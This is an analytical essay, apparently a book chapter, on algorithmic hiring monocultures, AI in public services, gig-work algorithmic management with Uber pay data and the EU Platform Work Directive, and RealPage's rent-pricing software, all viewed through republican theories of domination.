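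In both cases, candidates average 1.5 wrongful rejections from five applications, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would find the same error rate in either market. The rate might also be equal for men and women, or for Black and White candidates, in which case the usual fairness tests would not detect a problem.

Competition between suppliers helps more than greater accuracy does. If the shared model made half as many errors as the employers' separate judgements, it would still shut out 15 percent of these candidates. If two employers used one model and three used another, and the models' errors were independent, the figure would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The employers could also keep the shared model but each consider one in five of the candidates it rejected, chosen at random. A candidate's chance of being considered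 by nobody would then fall from 30 percent to just under 10. Creel and Hellman suggested adding randomness to such decisions.

Employers may adopt a shared model even when they would do better as a group without it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagined two firms that hire one after the other. Each can use a shared ranking or its own judgement. If the ranking is more accurate than its own judgement, each firm may gain by using it, whatever the other does, yet the two can end up with worse staff overall than if neither had used it. When they share a ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on the list. Using its own judgement, it might have found a good candidate whom the first firm had underrated. This is a small example of Sartre's counter-finality, since two sensible decisions produce a result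 that neither firm wanted.

Evidence suggests that different models' errors are not independent. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial text, image and speech systems across eleven datasets. They found that all the available systems failed some of the same people, and that improving individual systems rarely reduced this problem.

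Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so an employer who switches supplier may get much the same mistakes. The study's findings on hiring come from a simulated labour market, so they do not measure how many real applicants such models have shut out.

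A shared model also affects who, if anyone, dominates the candidate. If one supplier can keep her out of most jobs in her field, restrained only by its own will, its power resembles that of an employers' blacklist, and Pettit and Lovett could call the supplier a dominator. If the employers use different models that happen to make the same mistakes, no supplier has this power over her. O'Shea's account fits the second case better, because employers who never consult each other still jointly determine whether she can earn a living. But she has nobody whose favour she could try to win, so the republican picture of a person watching her master's moods does not fit her well.

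If five employers with five vacancies reject this candidate, they will usually hire someone else, so the shared model need not increase unemployment. But it makes the same people bear more of it, and sending out more applications helps them less.

### Maas on domination in essential services

A jobseeker may find an employer who does not use the software, but a person who needs public benefits usually has only one place to apply. The philosopher Jonne Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024) and in her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), that the use of AI in services such as health care, finance, the courts and public administration can subject citizens to domination. People need these services to live as equals. Someone refused treatment, for example, may become too ill to work. Developers and the organisations that use their systems decide how the systems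 behave, and nothing adequately forces them to act in the public's interest. Citizens are therefore unfree even if the systems happen to treat them well.

When Maas writes of a system "dominating" people, she means that those who build and use it have power over them. She doubts that explaining the system's decisions would be enough to end this domination. A dictator could tell his subjects exactly when and why he would interfere in their lives, and they would still have no control over him.

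Maas's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which software was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. The real system assisted officials, but she imagines a fully automatic one to simplify the argument. The change matters because, in the real case, the public authority whose staff acted on the warnings is a possible dominator.

In her dissertation, Maas considers three accounts of who is dominated. On the first, a person is dominated if their important choices are open to uncontrolled interference through such a system. This raises the questions Gädeke asked about the mugger. Maas lives in the Netherlands and has no children, but she might have them one day, and it is unclear whether that possibility is enough for the benefits software to dominate her already.

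The second account, based on Gädeke's, explains domination by existing inequalities. On this account, the software dominates immigrants, whom Dutch society already disadvantages, but not Maas. Maas rejects this as an account of digital domination because it treats the technology as an addition to an older wrong. It also leaves out people such as teachers and scriptwriters, whose work ChatGPT disrupted whether or not they belonged to a disadvantaged group.

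Maas prefers a third account, in which domination comes from an economic order that lets companies release new technology before the public has any control over it. Opponents usually have to prove that an invention is harmful, which is difficult when it is new and its effects show up only in statistics. On this view, "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a digital society, even before people encounter a particular product.

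This account is much too broad. An innovator who may appear in the future is not yet an agent with power over anyone. In terms of Pettit's distinction, it is possible that such a person will appear, but it is not yet possible for that person to interfere. The account also fits Maas's own examples badly. She says it would be wrong to speak of domination in health care or the car industry because the law already regulates innovation there. Yet health care is one of the essential services she began with, and for years American hospitals used the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, despite the regulation. Her first account is more useful because it concerns particular systems and the organisations that control them.

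Maas's remedy does not depend on the third account. Many researchers recommend inviting the people a system will affect to help design it, but the developer usually decides whom to invite and whether to listen. Maas therefore wants participation to have "teeth". Her dissertation proposes that the law require an independent person or body, trained in this work, to join the design process. They would suggest whom to include and check that the developers took participants' views seriously. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The European Union's AI Act says only that organisations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate.

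A legal right of this kind would give people some control, which voluntary consultation does not. But a benefits system may affect millions of people, and the few who take part in its design cannot speak for all of them. Participation alone probably would not have exposed the flaw in the hospital program either. Patients might well have reported that Black people had trouble getting care, but the researchers needed scores, costs and medical records to show how this affected which patients the program selected.

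The hospital case also weakens Maas's claim that the opacity of AI makes accountability so difficult. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias and test a remedy without tracing every calculation inside the program, because they knew that it predicted cost and could compare its scores with patients' health. Maas's proposal would be stronger if it also gave independent researchers a right to obtain this information and individuals a right to appeal.

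### Changing the model or changing its consequences

People who take part in design could ask for a better model or ask the organisation to change what happens after the model's decision. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) compares these options in a simulation of mortgage lending.

Each applicant in their model has some probability, *p*, of paying on time. The lender approves everyone whose *p* is above a threshold. If an approved borrower pays on time, her *p* rises by an amount *k*, because she builds up credit and wealth. If she pays late, it falls by *c* times *k*, where *c* measures how severe the penalty is. Rejected applicants stay where they are. An approved borrower's expected change is therefore

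*k* × [*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)].

For example, a borrower might have a 70 percent chance of paying on time. If paying on time raises her *p* by 2 percentage points and paying late lowers it by 6, then *c* is 3 and her expected change is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6, a loss of 0.4 points. A lender that can only move its threshold must either reject her, which leaves her no better off, or give her a loan that makes her worse off on average. If paying late lowered her *p* by only 3 points, she could expect to gain 0.5 points from the same loan. Borrowers need a better than 75 percent chance of paying on time to expect any benefit under the harsher penalty, and a better than 60 percent chance under the milder one.

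Zhang and Hosoi then consider two groups, one of which starts with better chances of repayment throughout. They show that the best threshold for both groups leaves the gap in place. Moving the threshold can narrow the gap only by making the better-off group do worse, without helping the other. This result supports Kasirzadeh's point about Mandy more firmly than her own story does, because it follows from how the loans work rather than from a company's cynicism.

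The simulations compare three policies. The first changes only the threshold, the second also reduces the penalty for everyone, and the third reduces it only for the disadvantaged group. Because the third concentrates its resources on one group, Zhang and Hosoi assume that it can cut that group's penalty by twice as much. The best policy depends on the groups' starting points and on how much the policymaker values equality between them compared with overall gains.

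Surprisingly, a policymaker who cares mostly about equality often does best by changing only the threshold, since holding back the better-off group counts as progress. One who cares more about overall gains is more likely to reduce the penalty for the disadvantaged group, whose members may have more to gain. The case for structural reform in the simulation therefore depends on the policymaker's values, and is clearest for those who want to improve the lives of the worse-off and see no benefit in harming everyone else.

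The researchers also applied the model to mortgage applications from Massachusetts, estimating the risk of late payment for Black and White applicants. Where *c* was above 1 and the penalty could be reduced by a large amount, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone. But the researchers had to estimate risk from only four features of each loan, and they had no measurement of *c*, so they tried different values. The model also reconsiders every applicant at each step, which real lenders do not do, and it omits the cost to the lender of a milder penalty. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the mechanism than for choosing a policy for Massachusetts.

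The hospital study and the mortgage simulation suggest different remedies. The hospital software predicted the wrong outcome, so changing what it predicts could direct help to sicker patients even if nothing else changed. In the simulation, the gap remains even though the lender knows each applicant's chances perfectly, so a more accurate model would not narrow it. Reducing the penalty helps because a late payment then does less harm to the borrower.

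Zhang and Hosoi think their model may suit renters better than homeowners, because one missed payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing than to the loss of a mortgaged home. For tenants like Mary Louis, reducing *c* could mean giving them time to catch up before the landlord files for eviction, or keeping a filing that did not lead to eviction off their records. These changes would help even if landlords kept using the same screening software. They would not create more flats, so Zhang and Hosoi treat an increase in affordable housing as a separate reform that acts before any landlord or lender makes a decision.

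## App-based work under algorithmic management, 2020 to 2026

A tenant-screening score affects Sandy when she applies for a flat. Suppose that after the mall closes, she uses the car she bought to drive for a ride-hailing app. Software now affects almost every minute of her working day. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, rate and discipline work. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Algorithmic management has spread from taxis and food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation.

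### From logging on to losing the account

Sandy logs on and waits for a passenger, usually without pay. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's finding that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber still pays drivers only for driving to a passenger and for the trip itself. Extra drivers therefore cost the company very little and get passengers a car sooner, but each driver may wait longer for a job.

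When someone requests a ride, the software picks a driver and sends her an offer, which she has to judge on whatever the company shows her. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, cite research by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who found that an Uber driver saw the passenger's average rating but not the destination. She might therefore accept a trip that leaves her on the far side of the city. She can decline, but drivers who spoke to Binns and colleagues suspected that the app sent fewer offers to drivers who declined, and they had no way to check.

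Uber originally set British fares by distance and time and kept a fixed share, 20 percent and later 25. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. Uber now shows them its average share for the week, but not for each trip.

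After the trip, the passenger rates the driver. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found in 2015 that drivers whose average fell below 4.7 out of 5 feared for their jobs. Muldoon and Raekstad report that good ratings and a high acceptance rate could earn a driver guaranteed hourly pay, while poor ratings could lead the company to close her account, which the industry calls "deactivation". Some workers lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision, and those who asked questions often got a template reply first. Much of this evidence is from 2021 or earlier, and companies differ. Couriers for the food app Wolt described its methods as less harsh than Uber's.

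### Uber drivers' own records

Until recently, researchers knew little about how such systems affected pay over time, because the companies held the data. But people in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 Uber drivers obtained theirs and gave it to Binns and colleagues at Oxford. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

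Drivers' average pay per hour logged in fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs. Measured only over the time Uber pays for, average pay fell much less, from £37.01 an hour to £35.91. These figures imply that paid time dropped from roughly 60 to 53 percent of the time drivers spent on the app, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

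Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company has said, but the median share rose to 29 percent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. The amount left after paying the driver rose from £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. If these amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which was high in those years, the real increase was smaller.

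Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict the next year's pay. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips explained about 84 percent of the variation in 2022 pay. One trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average every time. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained about 89 percent of the variation in 2024 pay. Pay under the new system therefore follows patterns, and drivers may learn some of them in time, but what they had learned before 2023 suddenly became much less useful.

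The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and drivers in the study mentioned a large influx of drivers, which alone could explain longer waits. People who seek help from Worker Info Exchange may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. The uneven split of fares is more certain, because it follows directly from the new way of setting prices.

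Evidence from the United States is harder to interpret. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects drivers' records for labour organisers, found that passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride between 2017 and 2024. Drivers received $13.60 of this in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. But Uber changed its pricing during those years without publishing when or where, so the averages combine several pricing systems.

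A republican can object to how the company introduced dynamic pricing without proving that pay fell. One driver in the Oxford study said they had all agreed to it "because we do not have any other option". Even if every driver had earned more afterwards, the company would still have changed how their pay was set without giving them any control over the decision.

### The people behind the software

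Muldoon and Raekstad call this algorithmic domination. In their definition, a person suffers it when she is subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines at least part of how that power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach her without anyone interpreting them or making a decision.

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the software increases three powers that bosses already had: controlling information, deciding who does which task and how, and assessing workers to reward or punish them. A human supervisor can watch only a few people at a time and may make an exception for a good reason. An app can change the offers it sends to thousands of drivers at once, and none of them can bargain with it. Workers value choosing their hours, but Muldoon and Raekstad point out that companies also use variable pay to influence when people log on and how long they stay.

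The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes the change differently in his 2023 book *Technofeudalism*, writing that algorithms have already replaced bosses in delivery, transport and warehouses. This describes the experience well, since Sandy might work for years without speaking to a manager. But the software is not literally her master, since it did not decide to stop showing her what passengers pay.

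Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the company's owners and managers dominate the worker. The owners and managers share beliefs and intentions and act together, so they form the kind of group agent Pettit requires. They would still dominate her if the system ran without human help, because they chose to introduce it and choose to keep it running. This position is close to the facilitation view, because it treats the software as helping people dominate others. Muldoon and Raekstad leave open whether an impersonal system could ever dominate anyone. They mention Blunt's example of a legislator who sets up a regime of automata and then dies. Nobody is left to change the rules, so it is hard to name a present dominator. Uber is very different, because its managers can rewrite the rules whenever they like.

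Cooperatives provide some evidence that whether software dominates workers depends more on who controls it than on what it does. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, has software that matches couriers with orders and calculates routes, much as a commercial app does. But the couriers own and run the business, so they can decide together what counts as an acceptable delivery time and what the software should optimize for. Muldoon and Raekstad admit that managers could come to dominate a cooperative whose members do not use their votes.

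Their argument has a difficulty because much of what an app does is make offers, which Pettit does not normally count as interference. Muldoon and Raekstad count a change in pay as interference because it replaces one of the worker's options with a worse one. This is convincing for a driver who had relied for years on receiving 75 percent of the fare, but less so for someone who joined last month and has only known variable offers. This is O'Shea's worry about defining interference by what people have come to expect. Other parts of the system fit the definition more easily. The company penalises one of Sandy's choices if the app sends her fewer offers because she declined a trip, and it clearly interferes when it closes her account.

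### Why consent and leaving may not be enough

The philosopher Bernd Hoeksema accepts that companies can dominate people, but he thinks republican theorists should give priority to the economic and technical infrastructure behind them. On a ride-hailing app, drivers and passengers each attract more of the other, so investors may accept years of losses while the company grows. By the time investors expect a return, many drivers depend on the company for a living, and it controls the data and sets the terms on which drivers meet passengers.

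On this view, asking for a driver's consent gives her little protection, because she can refuse the new terms only by giving up the work. A right to leave also helps little if the other apps in her city have similar terms or few passengers. Hoeksema also draws on the political theorist Michael Thompson's idea of "constitutive domination", which is power over the norms and habits that people take for granted. Internet users click through so many consent notices that they may come to see giving up their data as normal.

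The Oxford study supports Hoeksema's point about consent more than his point about habit. Its drivers had accepted dynamic pricing without agreeing that it was fair. They questioned passengers about fares, complained to Uber and gave their records to researchers. Their problem was that understanding the system did not enable them to change it.

Hoeksema may also underrate the value of being able to leave. Leaving is harder than it needs to be if a driver has to start again without ratings on a rival app. A law that let her take her ratings with her would weaken the company's power over her, at least in a city with several busy apps, but it would achieve almost nothing in a city with only one, where Hoeksema's argument would apply in full.

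### Small powers that add up

Few of the decisions that affect Sandy matter much on their own. She might wait ten minutes longer than usual, or get an offer that is slightly too low. Tom O'Shea introduced the term "micro-domination" for this kind of power in 2018, while writing about disability. His example was a psychiatric patient whose nurses decided when she could use the phone and who she could spend time with. No single decision was important enough to take to a tribunal, but together they had a large effect on her life.

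John Danaher applied the idea to algorithms that steer people's everyday choices. Someone might let one program choose her route to the shops, another suggest what to cook and a third recommend a brand. Danaher worried that many small influences could together subject people to "algorithmic masters". But the programs may belong to different companies, none of which has much power over her. The idea fits app-based work better, because a single company controls Sandy's offers, pay, rating and access to the app. If it paid her 50 cents less on each of 100 trips a week, she would lose $2,500 over fifty weeks, although the loss on any one trip would be too small to be worth disputing.

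Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, explains why the usual safeguards tend to miss such cases. He imagines a factory manager who decides each week whether to give a worker the most repetitive tasks. One week of these tasks does no lasting harm, but a career of them will injure her. An inspector who checks separately whether each of the manager's powers could cause serious injury may approve them all. Pettit's eyeball test can fail in the same way. Pettit could agree that the psychiatric patient has reason to defer to her nurses if he considers all their powers together, but an official with a checklist might never consider them that way. Looking at the whole relationship is better but still difficult, because nobody knows at the start how long it will last.

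Complaints procedures have a related weakness, since they take effect only when someone objects strongly enough to use them. Lazar therefore prefers to democratise the institutions that hold the power, so that people do not have to dispute each use of it. The Oxford study suggests that pooling drivers' records could be another safeguard, since the combined records of many drivers over several years revealed changes that none of them could have measured alone.

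Lazar limits domination to relationships that are hard to leave, such as a driver's relationship with a platform when the driver has a car loan and no other work. Without this limit, micro-domination could easily include every shop that adjusts its prices, even if its customers can easily shop elsewhere.

### The boss who has no choice

Muldoon and Raekstad's account depends on the company being able to act differently. Michael Thompson has denied that employers can do this in the way Pettit's theory requires. He imagines a factory owner who can move production abroad, where labour is cheaper. Whatever kind of person the owner is, the pressure to make a profit will probably lead him to move. Thompson concludes that the workers depend less on him than on the economic system. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper also by Lazar, sets out the strongest version of the argument:

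1. An employer personally dominates his workers only if he can voluntarily choose how to treat them.
2. The market compels him to get as much as possible out of them.
3. He therefore has no voluntary choice about how to treat them.
4. So he does not personally dominate them.

An app company could similarly say that if it paid drivers for waiting, it would have to raise fares or accept lower profits, and might lose passengers or investors to a rival that did neither.

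Lazar replies that the third step does not follow from the second. Even if the market determined every decision that affects profit, an employer would still be free to make many others. The employer could harass workers, or use the position to influence their politics, without losing money, so the workers would still be at the employer's mercy.

He also rejects the second step, because by Serena Olsaretti's test the market forces an owner's choice only if every alternative would make the owner's well-being unacceptably low. A factory owner who keeps production at home will probably earn less, but he will not go hungry, so the market does not force him to leave.

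This works well for an owner but less well for a company, which has no well-being. If the only alternative to low pay were bankruptcy, the owners might still live comfortably, but the group agent that Muldoon and Raekstad call the dominator would no longer exist. A small firm that supplies couriers to a delivery app could be in this position. It may have no real choice about pay, though it can still decide who gets the best shifts. Uber seems to have more choice. It kept a fixed share of British fares for years before it chose to vary the split, and it could have shown drivers the passenger's fare under either system.

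Lazar concedes that being able to act differently does not make an employer likely to do so. Anyone who wants to predict or change employers' behavior should study the market's incentives, not the employers' characters. Even cooperatives face the market pressure that Roberts describes, and Muldoon and Raekstad mention Rosa Luxemburg's argument that cooperatives must either adopt the methods of capitalist firms or close. But workers can be subject to both a boss and the market, so market pressure is no reason to excuse the boss.

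### The Platform Work Directive

If competition discourages any one company from treating its workers better, a law that binds every company should help. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, required member states to put such rules into national law by 2 December 2026.

Under the directive, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The rules on software also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. They include these requirements:

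- Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decision they automate, which main factors the system takes into account, how much each counts, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result.
- They may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective action.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it.
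- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons.
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. They must employ enough competent staff to oversee the system, give them the authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.
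- Workers can take their data, including ratings and reviews, to another platform.

The rule about closing accounts deals with the most serious power an app company has over a worker. Its value will depend on whether the person who decides really considers the case, and the doctors who mostly followed the hospital software's scores give us reason to doubt that. The right to an explanation would reduce the secrecy that Muldoon and Raekstad describe, but people can understand a power without controlling it, as Maas says of the dictator who explains himself. The regular evaluation is more promising against micro-domination, because it can examine the combined effect of many small decisions that nobody would contest separately. None of these rules sets a minimum rate of pay or limits the company's share of a fare. However, a driver who wins employee status may gain a minimum wage under national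 law, which could mean the company has to pay for her waiting time.

Most governments missed the deadline, and unions feared that some countries would also weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026). Haász lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the four countries that met it (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, without Lithuania. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully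 and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

Germany was among the countries without a law. In the autumn its upper house, the Bundesrat, called on the government to present a draft bill and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting in food delivery. One company's app can direct a subcontracted courier's work while another company is her legal employer. Each can then refer her complaint to the other, much as the landlord and the scoring firm did with Mary Louis. Under the directive, states must give subcontracted workers the same protection as those with a direct contract, but they must make both companies liable only "where appropriate".

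## Automated rent setting, 2022 to 2026

Unlike a ride-hailing company, which sets terms for the drivers on its own app, the Texas software company RealPage recommends rents to landlords who are supposed to compete with one another. In 2022 ProPublica reported that RealPage's software was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could amount to a cartel, and dozens of tenants sued. The case is a hard test for theories of domination because landlords who never spoke to each other may have raised rents together, and it is unclear whether anyone decided that they should.

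### From lease records to a recommended rent

Large landlords use management software to collect rent, track leases and log repairs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's main pricing products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), used records from this software, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Most of this information is private. An advertisement gives the asking rent, but not what the last tenant agreed to pay or how many leases are about to end.

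AIRM uses one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building, and two others to predict whether tenants with expiring leases will renew. The software combines these predictions with other information to estimate the building's supply and demand, then recommends a rent. RealPage has said that a building's own leases and vacancies determine whether its rent should rise or fall, and that pooled data from many sources help determine by how much. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from a competitor in 2017, relies on data that landlords enter themselves.

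RealPage says landlords may follow, change or ignore its recommendations, but managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, drawing on the government's complaint, said RealPage pushed clients to turn on automatic acceptance. To reject a recommendation, AIRM users had to give a business reason for each floor plan.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage's software, and that each landlord, by signing its own contract with RealPage, had agreed to use a product that aligned its prices with its competitors'. The software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents above the competitive level, and RealPage held meetings at which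 competing clients discussed pricing. The plaintiffs also accused RealPage of using its data to monopolise the market for such software.

Prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within eleven months. A landlord who had been charging too little could have done the same with any competent advice, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Deciding between the two accounts requires knowing what rents would have been if each landlord had considered only its own profit.

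### Testing whether landlords priced as one

Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and earns $700 a month on each after costs. If she raises the rent by $20, three tenants leave. She gains $1,940 a month from the 97 who stay but loses $2,100 from the three who leave, so she is $160 worse off. Now suppose one of the three moves to a building whose owner uses the same software and also earns $700 a month on the flat. Together, the two landlords are $540 a month better off. The software would therefore recommend the increase if it were set to maximise its clients' joint profit, but not if it were set to maximise each client's own profit.

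Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to find out which kind of pricing American landlords were using. They had yearly rents and occupancy for buildings in fifty metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, covering 37,216 buildings and 7.2 million flats by the last year. No register of pricing software users existed, so they compiled one by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media. They estimate that by 2019 about a quarter of the buildings, and all of the twenty largest management companies, had adopted the software.

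Their first finding is favourable to the software, because it suggests that the software helped landlords adjust to the market faster in both the downturn and the recovery. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used it charged lower rents than comparable landlords and filled more of their flats. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents than comparable landlords and left more flats empty.

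However, in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster reactions to demand cannot explain this, because as adoption spread they would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. A hidden rise in landlords' costs could explain it, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a test that deals with costs directly.

Calder-Wang and Kim first estimated how renters in ten cities chose between buildings from 2009 to 2019. A building that raised its rent by 1 percent on its own typically lost about 3.3 percent of its demand, but if all the buildings in the data did so together, they lost only 1.3 percent, because renters had fewer alternatives. From these responses, they calculated the markup (the rent minus the cost of supplying the flat) that landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and the markup they would charge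 if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit.

Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives a different estimate of the landlord's costs. If the assumption behind a markup is right, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to things that affect markups but not costs, such as how closely competing buildings resemble one another. The test compares how closely each assumption meets this condition. A positive score favours the joint-profit assumption, and a score above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

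For 2009 to 2017, the score was 2.93 among RealPage's users and 2.67 among LRO's. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups, whose software then came from rival companies. This pattern is harder to explain by a general trend in the housing market, which should have affected both groups alike. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the score for full coordination across all its customers was only 1.48. That fits RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate.

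The test shows only which of two models fits better, so it cannot show that landlords agreed to anything. Calder-Wang and Kim say they do not detect an act of coordination. RealPage might have programmed its software to maximise joint profit, or the software might have learned to do so. The result might also come from a mistake, such as ignoring how competitors would respond or underestimating how readily renters leave. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a vendor should want to recommend competitive prices, because inflated ones could put off customers. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a vendor could also want to recommend coordinated prices, since these become more profitable as more landlords join.

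### Estimates of $25, $53 and $70

For 2019, the difference between the two markups averages $24.90 a month for each flat whose landlord used the software. RealPage's figures imply that landlords were using its products for about 4.2 million flats in 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not follow from its other numbers.

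Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later give $53 instead. According to the paper, landlords would charge $53.10 more if RealPage came to maximise profit jointly across all its customers, including those who had come with LRO. The evidence that this had happened is weak, because the test for the merged company was inconclusive and the two systems apparently ran separately. The $25 figure is therefore the better estimate of the effect by 2019, though rents might later rise by the $53 in the slides. The slides also include the disclaimer that the findings are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

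In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost of coordination among landlords at $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and at $3.8 billion for 2023. The council used more recent rents, but its data described whole metropolitan areas rather than buildings. It assumed that landlords were coordinating, citing the earlier work at Wharton, Calder-Wang's business school, as support, so its estimate is not independent evidence that coordination occurred.

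Shared data could also change rents without collusion, because a landlord who knows more about demand may set a different rent out of self-interest alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this effect from that of collusion. It calculates the range of costs at which the observed rents could be profitable for each landlord acting alone, under any pattern of shared information. If no plausible cost falls in that range, better information cannot fully explain the rents, and landlords must have had some reason to fear retaliation if they cut them. The abstract of this preliminary draft does not estimate how much of the rent increase each effect explains.

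*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, makes the sharpest criticism. It summarises a model by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol. In February 2026, American apartment buildings were 94.3 percent full on average. If a landlord raises the rent, nearly full rivals cannot take many of the tenants who want to leave. Each landlord therefore already has considerable power over price, and coordination adds little to it.

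They also argue that the shared data can lower rents. A landlord who can see that a rival has many empty flats has reason to cut prices, and the rival has reason to respond. Better forecasts also help, because a landlord who is sure of next month's demand gains less by holding a flat empty for a richer tenant. On this view, the government's restrictions on data may prevent some of the competition they are meant to restore.

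The argument about capacity explains well why the estimated effect is small. Doane and colleagues put it at about 1.5 percent of rent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. But even $25 a month comes to about $300 a year for a household. Their other two arguments rest on a model and computer experiments rather than on rental records. They also fit poorly with Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that occupancy fell as more neighbouring landlords used the same software. Readers may want to know that Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on price-fixing cases involving algorithms, though this doesn't make their model wrong.

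### How programs can reach high prices without an agreement

RealPage's clients shared a vendor, but programs with separate owners and no shared data can also arrive at high prices. Suppose two landlords can each charge a low or a high rent. Each earns $10,000 a month if both charge the low rent, and $12,000 if both charge the high one. If only one charges the high rent, that landlord earns $6,000 and the other earns $14,000. In any single month, each landlord earns more by charging the low rent, whatever the other does.

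Suppose each landlord now uses a program that learns by trial and error and remembers recent rents. Both programs have come to charge the high rent, but they switch to the low one for two months after either of them cuts. If one program cuts, its landlord earns $14,000 in the first month and $10,000 in each of the next two, for a total of $34,000. Keeping the rent high would have earned $36,000 over the same three months. Neither landlord gains from a cut, so the high rents last, although the landlords have agreed on nothing and may not know why their rents are high.

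The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can discover such strategies on their own. In their simulations, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, responded to a price cut with a price war, and then gradually returned to high prices. The demonstration was important, but its conditions were far from those of a working rental market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which would take centuries for a landlord who changed rents once a day.

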